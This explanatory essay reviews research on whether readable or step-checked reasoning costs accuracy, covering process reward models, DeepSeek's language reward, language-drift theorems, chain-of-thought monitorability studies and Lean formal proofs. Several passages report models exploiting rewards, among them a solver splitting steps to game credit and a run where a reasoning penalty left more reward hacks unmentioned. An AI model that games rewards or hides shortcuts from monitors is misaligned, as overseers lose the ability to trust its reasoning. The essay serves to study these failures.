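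The two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and contained randomly chosen solutions, whereas the step labels came mainly from convincing but wrong solutions. Like the Tyrion solution, some of the outcome model's training examples reached the right answer despite containing a mistake.

To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the same solutions and varied only the labels. Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model instead. One set of small models was trained on its labels for each step, a second on its labels for whole solutions, and a third on labels from the answer key. The models trained on step labels were the best at picking a correct solution from 500, at every size of training set. Those trained on whole-solution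 labels came second, presumably because their labels, unlike the answer key, didn't reward right answers with bad reasoning. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the step labels, although those labels came from a process reward model rather than people.

The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent exams, which the solver couldn't have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model chose a right answer for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome reward model for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%. Part of the gap between the two reward models comes from the weakness of the outcome model, which beat majority voting in competition mathematics but did worse in calculus, chemistry and physics. The process reward model beat voting in all four subjects, by 4.5 to 20.4 percentage points.

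Uesato and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale. In their small experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better as their number grew. They think step labels help because the reward model learns from them where a solution went wrong. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information.

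OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concludes from these results that supervising the steps has a "negative alignment tax", at least for mathematics. It also says that this supervision directly trains the model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The solver that generated the 1,860 solutions was never rewarded for individual steps, and the reward models all chose from the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues showed that training a reward model on step labels makes it better at judging solutions. They didn't train a solver by reinforcement learning on that model's scores, so they couldn't find out whether the solver's reasoning would become clearer or its answers less accurate. They also didn't report how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning throughout, or test any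 safety property.

In Leike's terms, the performance tax on choosing solutions was −5.8 points, but the development tax was large. A program can compare final answers with a key using almost no resources, but people had to read hundreds of thousands of lines of mathematics to label the steps. All three methods of choosing also required generating the 1,860 solutions, which is a tax of 185,900% by Leike's measure compared with writing one solution.

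The remaining benefit is still useful, because a verifier that recognises right answers more often lets a developer get more of them from the same solver. This is one of the two ways a verifier can raise overall accuracy. Whether step labels also improve the solver is a separate question, and the developers of one prominent reasoning model decided that the labels weren't worth the effort.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

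*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a solver, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. DeepSeek suspected that training on human solutions first would limit what the solver could discover, so it skipped that stage. The solver's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek tried to correct both problems in the final model.

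DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too slow to collect in large numbers.
- A solver in long training learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

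The third reason is the most damaging to the idea of a negative tax. It means a reward model can rank a fixed solver's attempts well and still fail as a source of rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking solutions and guiding a search. The objection applies equally to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks.

However, the paper gives no accuracy figures for the attempts with process reward models, so readers can't tell how far they fell short or how hard DeepSeek tried. DeepSeek says its failures don't show that the method can't work. R1-Zero's success shows that step rewards aren't necessary for high accuracy on problems with an answer key, but it leaves open what they would have added.

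### Can answer labels replace step labels?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) model a solution mathematically as a series of H steps, each with its own reward. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

One can often work out the missing rewards from the totals. Suppose solutions made of steps A and B earn 0.9 and solutions made of steps A and C earn 0.4. Then B must be worth 0.5 more than C, although nobody has labelled either. Jia and colleagues do this for a whole dataset by finding the step rewards that best fit the totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting error in judging any solver $\pi$ is at most a constant times

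$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of labelled solutions and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some step from some position and how often the solver that produced the data took it.

For a fixed error, the number of solutions the bound requires grows with the cube of H, so solutions twice as long may require eight times as many examples. This growth is substantial, but researchers had feared it would be exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels do better in practice, the likely cause is a flaw in the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in the answers.

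This conclusion is weaker than it sounds for language models. The theorem works best when different solutions pass through the same positions. A language model's position is usually all the text it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word share no positions after it. In their analysis of a related training method, Jia and colleagues note that C then essentially becomes a ratio for whole solutions, which can be exponentially large. For example, if a solver has become twice as likely as before to take each of 20 steps, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to write the whole solution.

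The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so step labels and outcome labels describe the same goal. In the Tyrion solution they conflict, because the answer is right but a step is wrong. Even if outcome labels are enough to make a solver as accurate as possible, they may not be enough to make it reason soundly.

The same problem affects a popular way of labeling steps without people, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given point and a program counts how often the answer is right. Suppose the model's success rate is 0.5 from some point and 0.8 after one more step. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the improvement, 0.3, leads to the same best solver as rewarding the outcome. Rewarding the new success rate, 0.8, can lead to a worse one. Both rewards measure whether a step helps to reach the answer, so a lucky guess could score high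 and a valid step that leads nowhere could score low.

### Credit for the steps before a mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train solvers with a process reward model but use it only to locate the first mistake in a solution, because its exact scores are hard to interpret and often biased. They examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. Training on final answers penalises these correct steps along with the rest.

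The method gives every step of a right solution a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward across all attempts at that problem from each step's reward. Suppose there are two attempts, each with ten equally long steps, and one is right while the other makes its first mistake at step five. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.2, so the algorithm subtracts 0.6. Each step of the right attempt ends up with 0.4, the four correct steps of the wrong attempt with −0.1, and its other six with −0.6. Under an answer-only reward with the same subtraction, all ten steps of the wrong attempt would get −0.5. If both attempts went wrong at step five, the solver would learn nothing from the answer-only reward, while the new method would give the correct steps 0.3 and the others −0.2.

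The solver, which had to number its steps, soon learned to exploit this by splitting them into many tiny ones. This moved material from the first wrong step into correct steps before it and made solutions needlessly long. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, up to the length of the question. This is a small example of the problems DeepSeek had warned about, including the difficulty of defining a step.

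They compared their method with training on final answers alone and with an earlier method that adds the average step score to the reward for a right answer. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Final answers only | Average step score added | Correct opening rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
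| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The gains in the last column are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, and the reward model made each training step only about 10% slower. This is better evidence than OpenAI's that step-level feedback can make a solver more accurate, because here the feedback trained the solver. But the method gives full reward to any solution with the right answer, regardless of its steps, so the Tyrion solution would earn 1. Because the method doesn't require checkable solutions, its gain can't count as a negative legibility tax.

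The middle column is more relevant to the accuracy cost. Adding the average step score does lower the reward for a right answer with doubtful steps, and it reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Some or all of that loss may come from the reward model's errors, since the method also rewards wrong answers whose steps look plausible. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the solutions became sounder.

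They also prove a theorem that seems to contradict Jia and colleagues. For a problem that needs H correct steps and has few correct paths, they show that learning from final answers takes at least about $2^H/H$ attempts, while learning with credit for correct openings takes about H. With 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is roughly 52,000 attempts against 20. The theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Jia and colleagues assume that the data already include the steps a good solver would take. Liu and colleagues' solver has to find those steps itself, and it learns nothing from final answers until it happens to produce a complete solution.

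Their practical evidence for this is weaker. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed 32 times in a row but then succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct openings of its failed attempts. But it had 32 tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 more tries per problem, and it might have solved some of these problems with that many more tries from the beginning.

### Answers without proofs, and proofs without answers

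Suppose a problem asks for the largest number C such that a² + b² is at least Cab for all positive a and b. A solver can try a = b = 1, see that C can't exceed 2, and answer 2. The answer is right, but one test case doesn't show that the inequality always holds. To show that, the solver has to point out that a² + b² − 2ab is the square of a − b and so can't be negative.

IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad-level inequality problems, uses language-model judges to check the steps as well as the final answer. Requiring both to be right lowered models' measured accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points. In the DeepMind study, which used grade-school problems, even the worst solver made a wrong step in only about a fifth of the solutions that reached the right answer. Those problems leave little room for guessing, so they probably understate how often a right answer can come from flawed steps.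 The IneqMath figure is for models from 2025 or earlier, and its judges can make mistakes, but it shows why two solvers with the same final-answer accuracy may differ greatly in how many of their solutions would pass a check of the steps.

A theorem-proving task has no final answer to compare with a key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards its solver using a learned verifier that looks for flaws in informal proofs. The verifier can also report flaws that don't exist, which would teach the solver to avoid valid arguments. DeepSeek therefore added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported flaws are real. The solver also has an incentive to find and repair flaws in its own proof before submitting the final version.

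This design addresses some of the objections DeepSeek raised to process reward models earlier the same year. The verifier keeps learning as the solver improves, so the solver has less time to exploit any particular weakness. DeepSeek also no longer needs people to label the hardest proofs, because the system spends more computation verifying them and uses the results as new training labels. The objections about extra computation and more complicated training still apply.

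Comparing final-answer accuracy before and after such training would be a poor way to measure the loss in accuracy, since a solver that correctly identifies a theorem as true but can't prove it has failed at the task. How often the verifier accepts a flawed proof matters more. Each round, the solver starts as a copy of the verifier, so the two may well miss the same errors. If they do, running the verifier more times on a difficult proof could make the system more confident in a wrong label.

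## Keeping a model's reasoning readable during training

Step labels require a judge who can tell a sound step from a mistake. A developer without such a judge can still reward a solver for readable reasoning and use an answer key to check correctness. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1 because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In DeepSeek's test, the reward lowered accuracy slightly in programming and not noticeably in mathematics. But the readability requirement was very light, and some researchers think that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy more as solvers take on harder problems.

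### What an answer-only reward ignores

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, start from the formula for the reward. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If only the final answer counts, a solver's expected reward on problem $x$ is its chance of giving the right answer $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z),$$

where $z$ runs over every possible chain of thought. The wording of $z$ matters only through how often it leads to $y$. Suppose a solver can work out the age of Shawna's father either in plain sentences or in a private shorthand, and both lead to 45 in 90% of attempts. Any mixture of the two earns 0.9, so the reward gives no reason to prefer plain sentences. If the shorthand leads to 45 in 92% of attempts, the reward favours the shorthand.

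Sullivan and Koller call the result language drift. A mild case, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the solver writes exactly as people do, and grows large if the solver almost never writes things that people often write.

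Their first theorem is that training on answers alone puts no limit on drift. Suppose a solver always writes the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write for the problem, then gives the best answer. As this solver's share of a mixture with the original solver increases, the reward never falls, while the drift grows without limit. The second theorem is that training a solver to imitate a fixed set of texts does limit drift, because a solver that stopped producing anything like those texts would fit them worse.

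These theorems describe what training permits, and no real algorithm searches for the strangest chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller point to evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and accept that one imitation run could drift further than one reinforcement learning run. Developers can also penalise drift directly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero with a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of itself. However, DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could still move a long way over 10,400 steps.

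Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics. For each model, they did five runs with rewards based on the answer and five in which the model learned to imitate written solutions. They then cut off each chain of thought at ten points and had other models guess the answer from each partial chain, without seeing the problem.

| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After answer rewards | After imitation |
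|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% |

Sullivan and Koller found that the Gemma and Llama models' reasoning was harder to follow after training with answer rewards than after imitation training, even in versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer, while Gemma and Llama had to discover new ways of reasoning and picked up new ways of writing in the process.

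This is plausible, but with three models it is hard to separate the effect of the task's novelty from other differences between the models. The most accurate solver in the experiment lost no readability relative to imitation training. For Gemma and Llama, models from separate answer-training runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs. If larger models behave the same way, a developer can't rely on the same model trained in a separate run to read a solver's reasoning when people can't.

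### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek's remedy for R1 was to count words. The language-consistency reward is

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}},$$

calculated over the chain of thought and added to the other rewards. If 80 of 100 words are in English and English is the target, the solver earns 0.8. Suppose a right answer earns 1. A right answer with 60% English reasoning then earns 1.6 and a wrong answer with pure English reasoning earns 1, so the language reward can't make a wrong answer beat a right one.

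The language reward's influence depends on how well the solver already does on a problem. The training algorithm scores several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are all right, and their shares of English are 100%, 98%, 96% and 94%. Their rewards differ by at most 0.06, but after the division they become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training strongly favors purer English. If two of the four were wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and the language differences would have little effect. The language reward therefore acts mostly on problems the solver has mastered, which may help to limit the loss of accuracy.

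DeepSeek measured the loss in accuracy by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept to one language throughout with it. The reward left the model's mathematics scores about the same and made its coding scores slightly worse. DeepSeek plotted the scores but did not state the size of the drop. It kept the reward because people prefer the more readable output.

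This is the right design for measuring a legibility tax, since the two versions started from the same point and differed in one reward. But both had already learned from the examples of conversational, human-like reasoning that DeepSeek collected before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure any cost or benefit of those examples. The larger limitation is that the reward measures only which language the reasoning is in. An argument with a missing step gets full marks if it is in English, and so does nonsense made of English words. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too. A reader who knows both languages may follow mixed reasoning just as well.

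### Nonsense that the solver uses

Some reasoning is unreadable in any language. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage from the evaluation group METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5, with fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used a language model to look for such meaningless text. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes produce it in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing it lowers their accuracy considerably.

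So the unreadable passages probably aren't just noise. They may hold intermediate results in a form that only the solver can use, or they may let it do more computation before it answers. But removing them tests only a solver that already relies on them, and doesn't show whether it could have learned to do the same work in plain words. The removal could also lower accuracy by itself, because the solver may never have seen text like this in training. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable would require a second solver that had learned to reason legibly from the start.

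Illegible passages don't seem typical. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output). Several frontier models earned high grades for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. Developers can use such grades to detect a decline from one training run to the next, though Emmons and colleagues warn that the grades don't replace tests against deliberately evasive models.

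### Does limiting drift limit accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem looks like a proof that a legibility tax is unavoidable. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal{R}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}(\pi).$$

The proof starts with the solver that has the highest possible reward, which always gives the most likely answer in the key. People sometimes give other answers, to which this solver assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Any solver within a finite drift limit therefore earns less reward, and mixing in a little of the highest-reward solver raises both its reward and its drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance, at least when they train on problems at the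 frontier.

The trouble is that this kind of drift includes being right more often than people are. Take a question that people answer correctly with probability $p$, and a solver that answers it correctly with probability $q$. Suppose that whenever the solver gives an answer, it reasons exactly as people who give that answer do. Every chain of thought it writes is then ordinary human reasoning. Its drift is still

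$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1.

| Solver's accuracy | Drift if people are right 90% of the time | Drift if people are right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 6.78 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 | 9.06 |

Sullivan and Koller concede that all of the drift in their theorem can come from the answers, with no change in the reasoning, but reply that this would still be language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a solver that kept people's reasoning but gave right answers would be writing wrong arguments followed by right answers, so its words must have changed their meaning. This reply doesn't apply to the solver in the table, which writes the reasoning of the people who got the problem right, and writes it more often than people do. Sullivan and Koller assume that every combination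 of reasoning and answer has some probability in human text, so there is always some human reasoning that such a solver can write.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. With a drift limit of 0.6, the solver can reach 99.99% on the question that people usually get right, so the limit lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. On the question that people usually get wrong, the same limit caps accuracy at about 48%. In both cases the limit restricts how far the solver can outperform people, and the solver's prose is equally readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift, and that some tasks may need very little drift. Their experiments don't test this theorem either.

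They cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence for it. That reward came with a slight loss in coding and no clear loss in mathematics, which is weak support. It is also based on a word count, which is a very different constraint from a limit on $\mathrm{LD}$. A theorem about legibility would need a measure that separates how a solver writes from how often it is right.

### Twelve models and a correlation of −0.39

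If readability reduced accuracy, the most accurate solvers might be the hardest to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines 84,396 chains of thought written by 12 open models for 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a right answer, cut it off at many points and had two much weaker models continue from each one. They call a weak model's average accuracy over all the cuts "transfer utility". For example, if a weak model fails after seeing 20% or 40% of the reasoning and succeeds after 60%, 80% and 100%, its average over those five cuts is 0.6.

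Accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that the more accurate solver was always the less helpful one. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked eleventh of the 12 models in helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy, with 70%, and first in helpfulness, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in helpfulness. The rank correlation between the models' overall places in the two lists works out at about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The paper gives a narrow confidence interval for the −0.39, from −0.42 to −0.36, but that precision must come from the large number of problems and chains of thought, since there were only 12 solvers.

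Even a strong correlation wouldn't show how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained for legibility. The 12 models differ in size, data and developer, and the comparison doesn't include versions of one model trained with and without a demand for legibility. Suppose one developer's model is right 80% of the time and helps weak readers 40% of the time, while another developer's is right 50% of the time and helps 60% of the time. Each developer then trains a second version for legibility, which adds 10 points of helpfulness and leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy and helpfulness are still negatively correlated across the four models, even though the training didn't reduce accuracy in either case. The researchers caution against reading their correlations as causes, and suggest that the trade-off may exist only because nobody has trained these models for legibility.

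Reasoning can also help a weak model without being easy for a person to read. Longer reasoning tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens on average and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 and came second. The rankings stayed fairly similar after adjusting for length, so length didn't fully explain them. But a person with only 45 seconds to check the reasoning would probably prefer the shorter version.

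Whether helpful reasoning is easier to check depends on the subject. The researchers had weak models judge whether whole chains of thought were correct, including some with planted errors. In mathematics, the more helpful a solver's reasoning was, the more often the judge was right when it called a chain incorrect (a correlation of 0.90). In graduate-level science, the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, probably because checking a scientific claim requires facts that the judges didn't have.

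Existing reward models are unlikely to encourage this kind of legibility. On problems that all 12 solvers got right, the scores of two ordinary reward models and one process reward model barely correlated with transfer utility. A developer who wants this legibility would have to reward it separately.

### When monitoring gets easier without a reward

Answer-only training sometimes makes a solver easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of problem, with rewards only for accuracy and format. In most tests, they put a hint into a question and had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning for signs of the hint's influence. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72,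 and one that flags every case scores 0.

| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column probably overstates the gains. It compares the starting model's score with the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the first even if the model has not improved. The differences between rows are more informative. Instruction-following problems, which require a solver to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most. Adding 600 steps on them at the end of training also raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

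Monitorability and accuracy were positively correlated for some models and subjects and negatively correlated for others, which doesn't fit a general rule that better solvers must be more opaque. Some results did suggest a trade-off. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model much worse at other tasks. When Xiong and colleagues raised the smaller model's maximum response length during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, it became slightly more accurate, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on very hard problems also produced lower monitorability than training on easy ones (0.21 against 0.39), but it produced worse solvers too.

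Part of the improvement may not come from more informative reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models' answers tended to draw more on the question and less on the reasoning, judging by attention weights. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning looks faithful but didn't produce the answer. To check for this, they altered the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. This second measure mostly agreed with the first for the larger model, but for the smaller one the agreement was inconsistent outside mathematics.

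OpenAI's "monitorability tax" measures something different, the extra inference compute needed to use a smaller model that is easier to monitor. For example, if the smaller model used a quarter of the compute per word but had to write six times as many words to match a larger one, the tax would be 50%. The tax compares two models, so it doesn't show how rewarding readability would affect either of them. The benefit of longer reasoning at inference also doesn't conflict with Xiong and colleagues' result on length, because they changed how much a model could write during training.

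### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Rewards on reasoning can also change what a model mentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

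If the 26% is a fair estimate of the growth in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A careful reader could therefore still have seen most of the hacks. But someone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

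Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run, though this is only one pair of small runs. Earlier studies cited by Xiong and colleagues also found that rewarding a solver for satisfying a monitor made its reasoning less informative. The figures quoted don't include accuracy on the tasks, so we can't use them to estimate a legibility tax.

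Reasoning can pass a readability test and still be of little use to a verifier. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, a silent hack can have perfect legibility but poor coverage, meaning that a person can follow every sentence without finding the decision that mattered. DeepSeek's language reward probably carries less of this risk, because a model can satisfy it without leaving anything out. The risk is greater when a judge reads the reasoning and penalizes some of its content.

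DeepSeek shielded R1's reasoning from only some of this pressure. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning, but the safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the summary. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a separate translator partly to avoid such pressure.

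## Accuracy in informal and machine-checked proofs

Readable reasoning can omit an important step, and a person or a language model may miss the omission. A proof-checking program checks every step, so it can't make that mistake. In 2025 this reliability seemed to come with much lower accuracy, because models that could prove most of a set of problems in prose could prove very few in Lean. By late 2026, formal provers had solved every problem on two prominent tests, although some used a lot of computation.

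### How Lean checks a proof

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or model first writes its statement in Lean's language, including every assumption. The proof usually follows as a list of commands called tactics. Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the claims still to prove (the goals) and the facts available for proving them. A tactic changes this state, for example by splitting a goal into two cases or rewriting it with a known equation. The proof is finished when no goals remain. Most proofs also cite results from Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain.

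Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, explain that Lean's tactics only help to construct a proof, which a small core program called the kernel then checks. Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it can't get a false theorem past the kernel. Users still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

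For a given statement, the kernel is therefore almost perfectly sound. It also accepts every valid proof that a solver writes out in full, but writing out every step is difficult.

Benchmark designers still have to close some loopholes. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the rest of the file still compiles. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which a weak filter that compiled each file and scanned its text let through proofs that depended on hidden axioms. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, therefore has Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof.

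### When n − 1 + 1 is not n

In ordinary mathematics, n − 1 + 1 = n needs no comment. For Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) it is false. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, and −1 isn't a natural number, so Lean sets 0 − 1 equal to 0. When n is 0, the left side is therefore 0 + 1 = 1. The equation holds for every other n, so the true version has an extra assumption:

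```
theorem remove_and_return (n : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ n) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The first line gives the assumption that n is at least 1, names it h, and states the equation. The second line cites a library result, that n − m + m = n whenever m is at most n, and uses h to show that this condition holds.

Suppose a prose proof removes one point from a network of n points, proves something about the other n − 1, and then puts the point back. The writer wouldn't bother to say that n is at least 1, since there was a point to remove. In Lean, the solver has to realise that the equation (n − 1) + 1 = n depends on this fact, prove the fact, and supply it in the right place.

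Textbook problems also leave assumptions unstated. One exam problem in Pu, Zhang and colleagues' *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of theorems in mathematical analysis, is to prove that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space contains a point closest to any given point. The claim is false for an empty set, which has no points. The exam leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty, so Pu and colleagues had to add it to the Lean version.

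A single solution can contain many of these small obligations. *ProofGap* (2026) converts the individual steps of textbook solutions into formal claims for a model to prove. Solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises yielded 26,116 such claims, or nearly nine per exercise.

### Where formal attempts fail

Mathlib, Lean's library, sometimes lacks the mathematics a problem needs. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems but left 23 out of its Lean test for this reason. Some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry, for instance, required definitions that nobody had yet formalised.

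In other cases Lean can express the problem, but the solver has to prove standard results before it can start. One problem in Vals AI's benchmark concerns the dimension of the intersection of two geometric objects defined by polynomials. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory before it reached the statement. A solver writing in prose could have cited the standard theorems in a sentence or two.

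A result may also be in Mathlib under a name that the solver doesn't know. Pu and colleagues found that models often guess a plausible name from the library's naming conventions, or use a real name without opening the part of the library that contains it. A human reader would probably forgive either mistake, but Lean reports an unknown identifier and the proof fails. These errors and unfinished proofs caused most of the failures that Pu and colleagues examined.

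Types also make Lean proofs harder to write. Every object in Lean has a type, and the real numbers have a different type from the extended non-negative real numbers, which include infinity. Mathlib uses the extended type for the measure of a set (its length, area or probability) because a measure can be infinite. A prose proof can use the two types interchangeably, but a Lean proof has to convert one into the other and often has to show that the measure is finite.

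Proofs are often left unfinished because the model relies on a tactic that can't handle the step. For example, it may apply a tactic for linear arithmetic to a complicated non-linear inequality or a claim about divisibility. In prose, the same model could have called the step clear without proving it. Other proofs establish only a weaker claim or skip a case.

Pure syntax errors were the least common kind in Pu and colleagues' sample and are probably the easiest to repair. Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three rounds. The models fixed many local mistakes, but most of the remaining failures were unproved goals, misapplied theorems and mismatched types.

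A test without Lean or Mathlib helps separate faulty reasoning from faulty notation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write logic proofs in a language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Their checker ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. They found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof even when they carried it out badly. Models also wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation. Some failures in formal proofs are therefore errors of reasoning rather than notation, and an informal grader might have missed them.

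### The same problems in prose and in Lean

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experienced judges grade 5,062 informal proofs by six language models. The problems included 114 from PutnamBench, which translates problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American undergraduate competition, into Lean. The best informal model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved almost 83% of the 114. The paper reports that the best open formal prover of the time, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19% of PutnamBench.

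The real figure was probably lower. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard, which lists Goedel-Prover-V2 as solving 86 of 672 problems, or about 13%. Gemini's 83% corresponds to about 94 proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't test Gemini on the other 558 problems, but even if it had failed them all, it would have proved more of the benchmark than Goedel-Prover-V2 did.

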